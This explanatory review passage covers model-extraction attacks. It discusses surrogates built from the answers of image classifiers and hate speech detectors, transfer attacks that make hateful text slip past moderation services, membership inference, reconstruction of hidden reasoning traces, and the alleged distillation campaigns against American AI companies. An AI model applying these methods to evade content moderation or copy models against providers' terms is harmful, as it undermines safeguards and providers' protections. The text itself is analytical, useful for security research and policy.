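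### Where a GAN still helps

An attacker copying an ordinary photograph classifier behind a paid API now has little reason to train a generator, because public photographs give a similar copy with far fewer queries.

A generator may still be worthwhile when queries are free, as they can be for a protected model on the attacker's own device. On CIFAR-100, *CaBaGe* used 10 million soft labels to reach 98% of a ResNet-34's accuracy, while E³ used 100,000 to reach 88% of the accuracy of a better ResNet-34. Some of that gap may come from the difference in targets, but *CaBaGe*'s larger query budget probably helped too.

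A GAN can also stretch a narrow set of proxy pictures, as Black-Box Ripper did with photographs from only six classes.

Training a generator from scratch makes the most sense when the target's inputs resemble nothing public, because neither ImageNet nor Stable Diffusion would help much. This case remains largely untested. *CaBaGe* notes that it is unknown how well current methods would copy models trained on uneven classes or on data other than images. Even on photographs, its copy reached only 15.36% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, after 2 million hard-label queries, compared with 59.28% for the target. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* says that data-free attacks are not an immediate concern because they scale poorly to more valuable problems.

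## What a surrogate lets its holder do

How good a surrogate has to be depends on its use. The label-only surrogate of Zhang and colleagues was a poor classifier, yet its adversarial examples nearly always fooled the target. A surrogate can also help its holder learn about the target's training data, avoid paying for the target, or study how the target makes decisions. Researchers have tested surrogates for creating adversarial examples far more thoroughly than for these other uses.

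### Fooling the target

A standard way to make an adversarial example is to repeat the loss-gradient step of Jacobian-based augmentation several times on the surrogate. Each step moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that makes the correct label less likely. Every pixel must stay within a set distance of its original value, so the picture looks much the same to a person. The attacker then sends the picture to the target.

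A picture altered to fool the surrogate often fools the target too, because the signs of their slopes tend to agree. Suppose a target outputs "yes" when 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 1 is positive, and the surrogate has learned 1.6x₁ − 2.5x₂ − 0.8 instead. For the input (1, 0.2), the totals are 0.4 and 0.3, so both models output "yes". To reduce the surrogate's total, the attacker uses the signs of its weights and lowers the first feature while raising the second. Changing each by 0.1 gives totals of −0.1 and −0.11, so both models now output "no". The attack works because the surrogate's weights have the right signs, even though their values are wrong. In a photograph, thousands of tiny changes add up, so the attack can work even if many of the signs are wrong.

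A change of 0.075 would have fooled the surrogate but not the target, whose total would still be 0.025. An attacker who stops as soon as the surrogate changes its answer may therefore stop too early.

Papernot and colleagues gave the first practical demonstration on remote services, attacking classifiers they had trained through their own accounts. Their adversarial examples fooled MetaMind's classifier 84.24% of the time, although neither of their surrogates for it was more than 81.20% accurate. Logistic regression surrogates were enough to fool a model hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time. The attacks used only labels. They also got past some defences that had made adversarial examples harder to compute, because a defence built into the target doesn't change the surrogate. The researchers attributed the transfer to a correlation they found between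 the surrogates' gradients and the target's.

### Robust models as surrogates

Owners have since tried to make models harder to fool through adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, asked whether these robust models also make better surrogates. They trained four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each with and without adversarial training. They then changed each pixel of 2,000 ImageNet pictures by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on the altered pictures, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

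| Surrogate | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Robust surrogates were better against both kinds of target, by 35 points against robust targets but only six against ordinary ones. The finding therefore matters most to owners who have already made their models robust. Robust models from the same families were about 59% to 69% accurate on unaltered pictures, so attacks from ordinary surrogates had removed only part of their accuracy.

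Awad and colleagues suggest that robust models rely on features that many models share. When they mapped which pixels influenced the classification of an ostrich, the robust network relied on the head, body and legs, and the ordinary one on feather texture and patches of background. If so, an attack on the ostrich's shape should fool more models than an attack on its texture. This is plausible, but a few maps don't show that the shared features caused the attacks to transfer between models.

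None of these surrogates was trained on a target's answers. They transferred well partly because they and the targets were trained for the same public task, and an attacker who can train a surrogate for the same task doesn't need extraction. Extraction should help more when the target's task or training data are private. These experiments did not test whether adversarial training would also improve a surrogate trained on a target's answers.

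### Stolen hate speech detectors

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, which repeated a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues. The targets were three hate speech detectors: Google's Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and the openly available TweetHate. The researchers trained language-model classifiers on each detector's answers to up to 7,282 texts. The copies agreed with their targets on 92% to 95% of held-out texts.

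They then altered hateful texts, replacing words until the copy no longer flagged them. This worked on the copy 90% to 100% of the time, but the altered texts typically got past the real detector only 21% to 52% of the time. Attacks that queried the real detector throughout succeeded roughly 80% to 99% of the time. Using the copy's gradients helped somewhat, raising the best result against TweetHate from 51.3% to 63.9%. Each test used only 120 texts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the gap between the two kinds of attack is much larger.

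The high agreement is misleading because it was measured on ordinary texts, while the attack produces unusual ones close to the copy's decision boundary. Jagielski and colleagues had found the same problem with images. The text attack probably made the problem worse by stopping at the copy's boundary, as in the example with two features. The image attacks usually continue until they have used their whole allowance of pixel changes, which may be one reason attacks built on poor image surrogates can transfer so well.

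The direct attacks' success rates are somewhat inflated too. In small manual checks of most of these attacks, 70% to 100% of the altered texts were still equally hateful. The detector may have correctly let the others through.

### Attacking without a surrogate

An attacker can also search for an adversarial example by querying only the target. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can try random changes and keep those that lower the probability of the correct label. If it returns only labels, the attacker can start from a picture that the target already misclassifies and move it towards the original, using queries to check that it is still misclassified.

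These searches query the target for every input. Becker and colleagues found that most of their direct attacks took more than 100 queries per text, so labelling the 7,282 texts used to build a copy took no more queries than attacking about 70 texts directly. A surrogate is therefore most useful to someone who wants to attack many inputs and can accept a lower success rate. For a single input, querying the target directly is usually simpler.

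Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, combine the two approaches by training a small surrogate around a single picture:

1. Draw 10,000 pictures from a separate collection and send the target the 299 that are closest to the chosen one.
2. Train the surrogate on the target's answers and on the chosen picture.
3. Make adversarial examples on the surrogate and test them on the target.
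4. If they fail, add them to the training data with the target's answers, shrink the area of the search, and return to step 2.

The table compares this with three attacks that use no surrogate. The target was a ResNet-50 that classified ImageNet pictures and returned only labels. The last column gives the largest change to any pixel value in a picture, averaged over 100 pictures, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

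| Attack | Surrogate | Success | Average queries | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract And Conquer | Yes | 100% | 488 | 0.153 |
| GeoDA | No | 100% | 525 | 0.180 |
| HopSkipJump | No | 100% | 500 | 0.361 |
| Sign-OPT | No | 100% | 548 | 0.551 |

All four attacks always succeeded, so the surrogate's benefit was a smaller change to the picture, though only slightly smaller than GeoDA's. Even 0.153 is more than twice the limit of 16 out of 255 used in the experiments with robust models. It also exceeds the paper's stated initial search limit of 0.125, perhaps because the attack starts from randomly shifted copies of the picture. Against a vision transformer, a newer kind of image classifier, an attack called PAR needed only 322 queries. It changed some pixels drastically, but its total change was smaller than Contract And Conquer's.

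The paper's main claim is a guarantee that the attack succeeds within a fixed number of rounds. Training makes the surrogate give every failed example the target's label by at least some margin m, and its outputs can change by at most γ per unit of pixel change. The surrogate's label therefore can't change within a distance of m/γ from that example. Each round multiplies the search distance by at most t, a number below 1. The search area eventually becomes so small that the surrogate gives one label throughout it. But the proof assumes that the attack finds an adversarial example for the surrogate in every round, so one of the earlier examples must have fooled the target. The number of rounds needed is about

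ln(δγ/m) / ln(1/t)

where δ is the initial search distance. With the paper's values of δ = 0.125 and t = 0.99, and invented values of γ = 10 and m = 0.1, this gives 252 rounds. The experiments had room for only about 20 rounds of ten examples, so the attack's success in practice probably owes little to the guarantee.

The assumption that an adversarial example always exists for the surrogate is also strong. If the target gives the same label to every picture in the search area, no picture there can fool it, so the assumption must fail at some point. Chistyakova and Pautov think the assumption can be checked in practice, and they leave weakening it to future work.

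### Learning about the training data

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training set. With a medical model, a correct guess could reveal that someone was a patient. The attack can work because models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on than about new ones.

The attacker can't directly compare the target's answers on examples it trained on with its answers on other examples, because the target's training set is secret. A surrogate can serve as a shadow model, which is a model whose training set the attacker knows. The attacker records the surrogate's probabilities for examples it did and didn't train on, then trains a second classifier to tell the two groups apart. To judge whether a record was in the target's training set, the attacker still has to query the target about that record and apply the classifier to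 its answer.

Ye and colleagues tested this with the surrogates they trained on generated pictures and texts. They report the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and their attack reached 0.52 to 0.56 on five tasks. An attacker who knew the target's architecture and had a pool of data containing its training set reached 0.51 to 0.67. The attack's accuracy of 62.7% to 72.6% looks better, but accuracy depends on the cut-off and on the mix of members and non-members in the test.

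On CIFAR-10, using 256 shadow models instead of one raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.74. When the attacker accepted false alarms on 1% of non-members, the attack identified 24.7% of members instead of 3.2%. An attacker therefore learns little from a single surrogate but can threaten privacy with a large collection. Training the extra models takes more computing time but not necessarily more queries to the target, because the attacker can train many models on the same stored answers.

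Model inversion is an attempt to reconstruct a model's inputs from its outputs. Ye and colleagues trained a network to turn a list of probabilities back into a picture, using generated pictures and the probabilities the target returned for them. The target assigned 60.8% of the reconstructed CIFAR-10 pictures to the correct class, compared with 67.1% when the attacker had the target's training set. For skin cancer pictures, the figures were 78.1% and 79.6%. This attack doesn't use the surrogate, and to reconstruct another user's input, the attacker must somehow see the probabilities the target returned for it.

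The version for targets that return only labels is even weaker. It picks one generated picture to represent each class. The picture comes from a public image generator, so it mostly shows what that generator learned about the class. This weakens Ye and colleagues' warning that such a picture might expose a rare medical condition.

An attacker could also run inversion on the surrogate itself, using its gradients to adjust a picture until the surrogate assigned it to a class with high confidence. These experiments don't show whether the result would resemble the target's training data. Inverting a surrogate trained on generated pictures may produce something more like the attacker's own queries, because the surrogate was never trained on the target's data. The evidence supports using surrogates to calibrate membership inference, but doesn't establish that a surrogate contains private records.

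### Replacing the service

Someone who wants to stop paying for a model needs a copy that works about as well and costs less. At a flat price per query, a copy that takes 100,000 queries to train costs as much in fees as 100,000 ordinary uses. With that many queries, Zhu and colleagues trained a surrogate that was 94.01% accurate, compared with 95.94% for the target.

A company classifying a million photographs at Google's 2016 minimum price of $0.50 per thousand would pay $500. The queries needed to build a copy would cost $50. The copy would make about 19,300 more mistakes than the service, so the company would save about 2.3 cents per extra mistake, not counting the cost of training and running the copy. That may be acceptable for sorting holiday pictures, but not for checking insurance claims.

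Compared with training a model independently, copying mainly saves the cost of labels. The thief still has to collect inputs, train a network and run it. Zhu's team queried twice as many pictures as there are in the CIFAR-10 training set, so the copy wasn't obviously cheaper to train than the original. CIFAR-10's labels are also free, so a thief would do better to download the data and train on them. Copying makes more sense for data such as skin lesion images, where each label requires a doctor's time.

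But a method that needs many queries can use up the saving. At the same price, DFME's 20 million queries would have cost $10,000, enough to pay people to label 50,000 pictures at 20 cents each. Suitable pictures for a complex task can also be expensive to collect, so a thief may struggle to find good queries for the tasks whose labels are most worth stealing.

Average accuracy can hide weaknesses that matter to a business. The CIFAR-10 surrogate of Atli and colleagues was weak on horses, so it would have been nearly as good as the target for a car dealer but much worse for a stable. A copy also doesn't receive the original's updates. OpenAI replaced the moderation model in the original HateBench study with a newer one, which Becker and colleagues found slightly harder to fool, with attack success about five points lower. Someone with a copy of the old model would have to repeat the extraction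 to get that improvement. Copied language models can also lose the original's safeguards.

### Auditing a proprietary model

Extraction can also help people hold a model's owner to account. Companies sell scores that influence loans and prison sentences without disclosing how they calculate them. In *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018), an auditor trains one transparent model to imitate such scores and another to predict actual outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid, then compares the two models. If being young raises the risk score much more than it raises the observed default rate, the auditor has reason to question the score.

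An auditor can tell from a model's own answers, without a surrogate, whether it rejects more people from one group than from another. A surrogate helps the auditor work out which features produce the difference, or predict the model's answers for people outside the sample. For both uses, the auditor has to assume that a surrogate that agrees with the target on most people also resembles it in other ways.

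*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) questions this assumption. Many different surrogates are compatible with the target's answers to a limited set of queries. The paper calls the models that fit almost equally well a Rashomon set, and measures how much they differ.

An invented example with ten loan applicants, five from each of two groups, shows how their measures work.

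| Applicant | Group | Target | Stolen copy | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 2 | X | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 3 | X | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| 4 | X | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| 5 | X | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 6 | Y | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 7 | Y | accept | accept | accept | accept |
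| 8 | Y | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| 9 | Y | reject | reject | accept | reject |
| 10 | Y | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| **Fidelity** | | | 8/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| **Accepted, X and Y** | | 3/5, 3/5 | 2/5, 2/5 | 2/5, 4/5 | 4/5, 2/5 |

Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions on which any one variant differs from the stolen copy. Here each variant differs on two of the ten applicants, so the discrepancy is 20%. Ambiguity is the share of applicants for whom at least one variant differs from the copy. That is true of applicants 3, 4, 8 and 9, so the ambiguity is 40%.

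Statistical parity, one of the fairness measures, compares the groups' acceptance rates. The target and the stolen copy accept both groups equally often, while variant A favours group Y by 40 percentage points and variant B favours group X by 40. All three surrogates have the same fidelity, but an auditor would draw a different conclusion from each. Other measures compare these rates only among people who deserved acceptance, or only among those who didn't.

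Rashomon capacity measures how widely the variants' probabilities for a person are spread. With two classes, it is 0 bits if all the variants give the same probabilities and 1 bit if they range from certain acceptance to certain rejection.

### How much equally faithful copies differed

Baltz and colleagues trained one target model for each task and copied it with two attacks, one of them Knockoff Nets. They made the variants by applying dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units, to each stolen copy. They used ten dropout rates from 1% to 10%, with 5,000 variants at each rate for most tasks.

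The table shows their results for predictions about people in US census data at dropout rates of up to 3%.

| Prediction | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 20% to 74% | 8% to 10% |
| Employment | 28% to 65% | 3.8% to 5% |
| Staying at the same address | 40% to 100% | close to 0% |

Fidelity was above 91% on all three tasks with Knockoff Nets, and mostly above 85% with the other attack. As dropout increased on the chest X-ray task, fidelity stayed near 96%, but ambiguity rose from about 30% to more than 70%.

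These ambiguity figures overstate the risk of relying on one copy, because a person counts as ambiguous if a single variant out of 5,000 gives a different answer. If each variant changed a different 0.02% of decisions, ambiguity would be 100% and discrepancy only 0.02%, which may be roughly what happened with the prediction about addresses. Discrepancy is a better guide to that risk. High fidelity also limits discrepancy, because two surrogates that each agree with a target on 96% of inputs can disagree with each other on at most 8%.

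The fairness gaps between white and Black people also varied among the variants. The paper reports in its results that this variation was stronger for income and employment than for addresses, but names income and addresses in its discussion. In general, overall fidelity is least informative about small groups. If a surrogate has fidelity f and a group makes up a share g of the population, the surrogate could be wrong about the target's decision for up to (1 − f)/g of that group. At 95% fidelity, it could be wrong for up to half of a group that makes up 10% of the population.

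However, the variants are randomly damaged versions of a single copy, not independent thefts, and a thief or auditor would normally use the undamaged copy. Baltz and colleagues argue that they have probably underestimated the differences, because dropout produces only models close to the copy. That seems likely for discrepancy, but confirming it would take repeated extractions. They also used neural networks, whereas an auditor would prefer a transparent model. They didn't test whether equally faithful surrogates yield the same explanations for their decisions, which is the most important question for auditing.

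The results still give an auditor good reason to train several surrogates, check fidelity for each group, and report only what the surrogates have in common. To answer a question about a particular person, the auditor should query the target itself.

An attacker looking for adversarial examples has less to worry about, because they can test each one with a single query. Examples that fool several surrogates at once might also be more likely to fool the target, though Baltz and colleagues didn't test transferability. In membership inference, the attacker can't check whether a guess was right. Membership inference also relies on confidence, which varied considerably among equally faithful copies in some of the experiments. This may partly explain why 256 shadow models did so much better than one.

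For someone replacing a paid service with a copy, the copy's differences from the original matter only if particular decisions have to match. A shop that sorts photographs can accept a copy that makes different mistakes. A lender that switched to a copy might keep nearly the same overall accuracy but change its decision for one applicant in ten.

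## Copying language models through their APIs

Copying a language model follows the same steps as copying an image classifier. Because the answers are text, each one contains much more information for training the surrogate, but a faithful copy is harder to define. The practice has also become a diplomatic dispute, with American AI companies and the US government accusing Chinese developers of copying on a huge scale. The evidence that these developers tried is stronger than the evidence of how much it helped them.

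### What changes when the answer is text

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. The surrogate learns to predict each token y₁, y₂ and so on from the prompt x and the tokens before it:

L = −[ln s(y₁ | x) + ln s(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

Here s is the surrogate's probability for the token that the target produced. Suppose the target answers a question about the capital of France with two tokens, "Paris" and a full stop, and the surrogate gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8, or about 0.92. A 500-token answer contributes 500 terms to the loss, compared with one for a classifier's hard label.

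Each token is a kind of hard label, because the API usually hides the probabilities behind it. For this reason, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped build the open Olmo models, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation in the original sense isn't possible through an API, and that "synthetic data" would be a better name for what copiers do. However, a language model usually draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities, whereas a classifier always returns its top class. If the target gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1, about one answer in ten is "Sydney". The surrogate's average loss over many such answers is −(0.9 ln s_Canberra + 0.1 ln s_Sydney), which is the soft-label loss. A copier who collects enough text therefore learns something about the hidden probabilities, though far less efficiently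 than by reading them.

Random sampling also makes fidelity hard to define. Suppose a model answers "yes" to some question 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. Two runs of this model agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so a perfect copy would have a fidelity of only 58% on the question. Two longer answers can differ in every sentence and still mean the same thing. People can ask a language model about anything, so there is also no natural test set. Researchers mostly compare scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, or ask people which answer they prefer. Benchmark scores measure how able the copy is but not whether it behaves like the target.

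Copiers rarely want to reproduce the whole model. Open models such as Alibaba's Qwen already produce fluent text and contain a great deal of knowledge, so a copier can start from one of them and collect the target's answers only in areas where the open model is weak, such as programming. The copy should then be judged by how much of the gap between the starting model and the target the training closes. If the starting model solves 30% of a set of programming tasks, the target 80% and the copy 60%, the copy's normalised accuracy is 75% (60/80), but the training has closed only 60% of the gap (30 of 50 percentage points).

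### Why copiers don't need a GAN

A GAN's generator learns from small changes to its output, but text is made of discrete tokens, so it can't change by small amounts. A small change to the generator's weights usually leaves its sentence unchanged, and a larger one replaces a whole word. The GAN that Shi and colleagues trained on tweets avoided this problem by producing word counts, which can be used as input to a text classifier but not to a chatbot.

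Researchers have found ways to train GANs on text, but people copying a language model have little use for them, because anyone can write a suitable prompt and another language model can write thousands more. The Stanford team behind Alpaca, a chatbot from 2023, started with 175 tasks written by people and used an OpenAI model to expand them into 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500.

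### From nonsense questions to imitation chatbots

The first experiments copied models that did a single job. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2020), in *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, attacked classifiers and question-answering systems built on BERT, a pretrained network that Google had released in 2018. One target read a paragraph and picked out the words that answered a question. It scored about 91 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers. A copy trained on the target's answers to questions about Wikipedia paragraphs scored about 86. Another copy, trained on paragraphs of random words and questions assembled from the same words, scored about 79. The queries for each attack cost at most a few hundred dollars.

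Random noise did not work for training Papernot and colleagues' image surrogates, but nonsense text worked for Krishna and colleagues, probably because their copies started from BERT. Pretraining had probably already given the copies most of the information about English they needed, so they only had to learn the task from the target's answers. Copies without pretraining were much worse.

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied commercial translation services in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*. They sent the services ordinary sentences in one language and trained their own models on the translations. Translation suits this method because each sentence and its translation form a complete training example. The copies came within 0.6 points of three production systems on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations. The researchers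 used the copies to find inputs that made the real services mistranslate or drop part of a sentence.

Copying a general chatbot was harder. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated the imitation models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks, the imitations closed little or none of the gap between the starting model and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge, and the raters mistook the style for knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a larger or better starting model would help more than further imitation.

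### Training on reasoning traces

Since late 2024, many language models have written out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. This reasoning trace, or chain of thought, may include false starts, checks and corrections. It gives a surrogate more to learn from than the answer alone. For example, the answer to 17 × 24 is 408, but a trace might split the multiplication into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, add them, and check the result. These steps show a method that also works on other numbers.

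DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed how effective distillation could be using its own model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples made with R1, its reasoning model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American school students. The same starting model solved only 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it with reinforcement learning, which let it attempt problems and rewarded correct answers.

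Far fewer examples can be enough. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning traces for 1,000 questions from a Google model that displayed its reasoning at the time. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these traces for 26 minutes on 16 processors. The Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before this training and 15 afterwards, or 17 when the researchers made it think for longer. Thirty problems is a small test, but the improvement is too large for chance alone to explain, and copying the Google model's style can't help on problems with a single numerical answer.

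*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, by Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), suggests why so little data works. They trained a Qwen model of the same size on 17,000 traces, then repeated the training with traces damaged in various ways. Using traces that ended in wrong answers lowered the student's accuracy by only 3.2%, while shuffling or deleting steps did much more harm. The student seems to learn from the traces how to organise a long argument, and to rely on its pretraining for the mathematics.

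The 2023 finding therefore no longer holds as a general rule. Students trained on traces gain real ability in mathematics and programming, where a test can check the answer. But its claim about starting models has held up well, since these students were much stronger to begin with than the ones Gudibande and colleagues used, and traces appear to draw out existing knowledge more than they add new knowledge. These experiments don't show that a student learns a broad range of facts from a modest amount of imitation.

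Providers have responded by hiding the traces and showing customers a summary, which protects them only in part. Researchers have trained models on public data to reconstruct a hidden trace from what the customer can see, and these models recovered 81% of the tokens in DeepSeek-R1's traces. Students trained on reconstructed traces did better at mathematics, science and programming than students trained on answers alone or answers with summaries. The method also worked on answers from GPT-5 mini, whose traces OpenAI hides.

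OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a study of how much exact traces help a copy. OpenAI trained two copies of one pretrained student on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One student saw the exact traces, and the other saw what a customer sees, with summaries in place of the traces. The student with exact traces usually did better at first. After further training, it led only with the largest amount of computing per answer that OpenAI tested, and the other student did better with less, according to the Spanish news report *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (OKDiario, 2026). OpenAI still concludes that hiding traces can limit how much hacking ability a copy acquires. Since both students learned from the stronger model, the comparison measures the extra value of exact traces and gives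 little evidence of what distillation achieves overall.

### The accusations

AI companies' terms of service generally forbid customers to train competing models on the output of the companies' models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum, uses the term "adversarial distillation" for unauthorised distillation, to distinguish it from what companies do when they distil their own models.

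The first prominent accusation came after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of obtaining reasoning traces that OpenAI's API didn't normally show. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*.

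On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the US House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. In a report of the same date, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy the reasoning of its Gemini model in languages other than English. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes both documents.

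Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) gave the most detailed figures. The company alleged that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | What the prompts sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
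| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the three developers got around this by spreading their traffic over many accounts and resellers. It attributes the campaigns to them "with high confidence", based on internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations by other companies. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also watched MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic's account is accurate, this is good evidence of deliberate collection, but outsiders can't check the logs. The post also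 doesn't show which answers went into training or how much they improved any model.

OpenAI later described a July 2026 campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. ANI's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 such requests on 24 and 25 July from more than 4,000 users, who were part of a wider cluster of over 15,000. OpenAI linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot but couldn't tell whether a single actor was behind all of it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* quotes OpenAI as calling the attempts "not necessarily successful". By November OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to ANI's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Anthropic now attributes campaigns to seven Chinese labs,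 according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. The agencies also said that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that the Chinese government probably knew of the campaigns.

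Some of the agencies' dates are inconsistent. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the period would still be wrong. They also base their main conclusion on a weak inference, that the campaigns were important because they were large and sophisticated. A large campaign shows how much a company wanted the data, which may differ from how much the data helped.

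### What the accused have said

The companies have said little. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to CNN's request for comment in April. In July, Moonshot denied that it made Kimi K3 by distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it "too early" to judge whether the Chinese developer had used his company's models in this way. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press in September.

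Most of the replies have come from the Chinese government. In ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesperson urged the US to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited Chinese progress to self-reliance. The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

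Neither ministry addressed the specific account records. But the claim that distillation is common practice is true, and some Chinese researchers have published what they did. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for a November report, which The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research.

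### How much distillation helped

Lambert thinks the campaigns mattered less than the accusations imply, though his estimate of their effect varies greatly by company. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were about 1% of the total Anthropic reported. He thinks they were enough for an experiment, probably by a small team, with a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is 8 to 20 times the 20 billion tokens in a comparable training set for Olmo 3, and at least a thousand times what Gudibande and colleagues used. Lambert accepts that this much data could meaningfully improve a model.

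He has two reasons for doubting that it was decisive. Training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a student model worse, and researchers don't fully understand why, so using those answers to improve the student takes skill. The best models also now depend on reinforcement learning, in which the student has to learn from its own attempts. Producing those attempts takes most of the computation, and another company's model can't supply them.

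The second argument is right about the attempts, but reinforcement learning also requires problems to attempt and a way to grade the results. Anthropic says that copiers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks and, in DeepSeek's case, to score answers. A copier could therefore save a lot of work even on the part of training that it can't copy directly.

Officials and developers disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason they had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave figures. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with answers from the American models and once without, but only the accused companies could publish such a test. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding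 to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they decide on new restrictions.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has claimed that companies which distil American models "can never get ahead of us". There is reason to doubt this, because Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was for a time ahead of its larger Opus model, which Lambert attributes largely to good distillation from Opus within the company. He considers it unlikely but possible that a copier would overtake its source.

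### Whether copies lose their safeguards

The main argument for treating distillation as a security problem is safety. Anthropic says copies are "unlikely to retain" the protections that stop Claude from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that distillation allows foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols" (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). Neither Anthropic's post nor OpenAI's account of its cybersecurity study reports testing whether a copy still refuses dangerous requests.

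The claim is plausible because training on a model's answers may not copy its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen prompts and answers on the provider's servers. Training on the answers can't transfer these to a copy, so its developer has to build new ones. The provider also trains the model itself to refuse some requests. A surrogate can learn to refuse if its training data contain refusals, but someone collecting answers to programming questions would see few of them. Most of the protection would therefore be missing from the data, so a copier wouldn't need to strip anything out, as Kratsios suggests.

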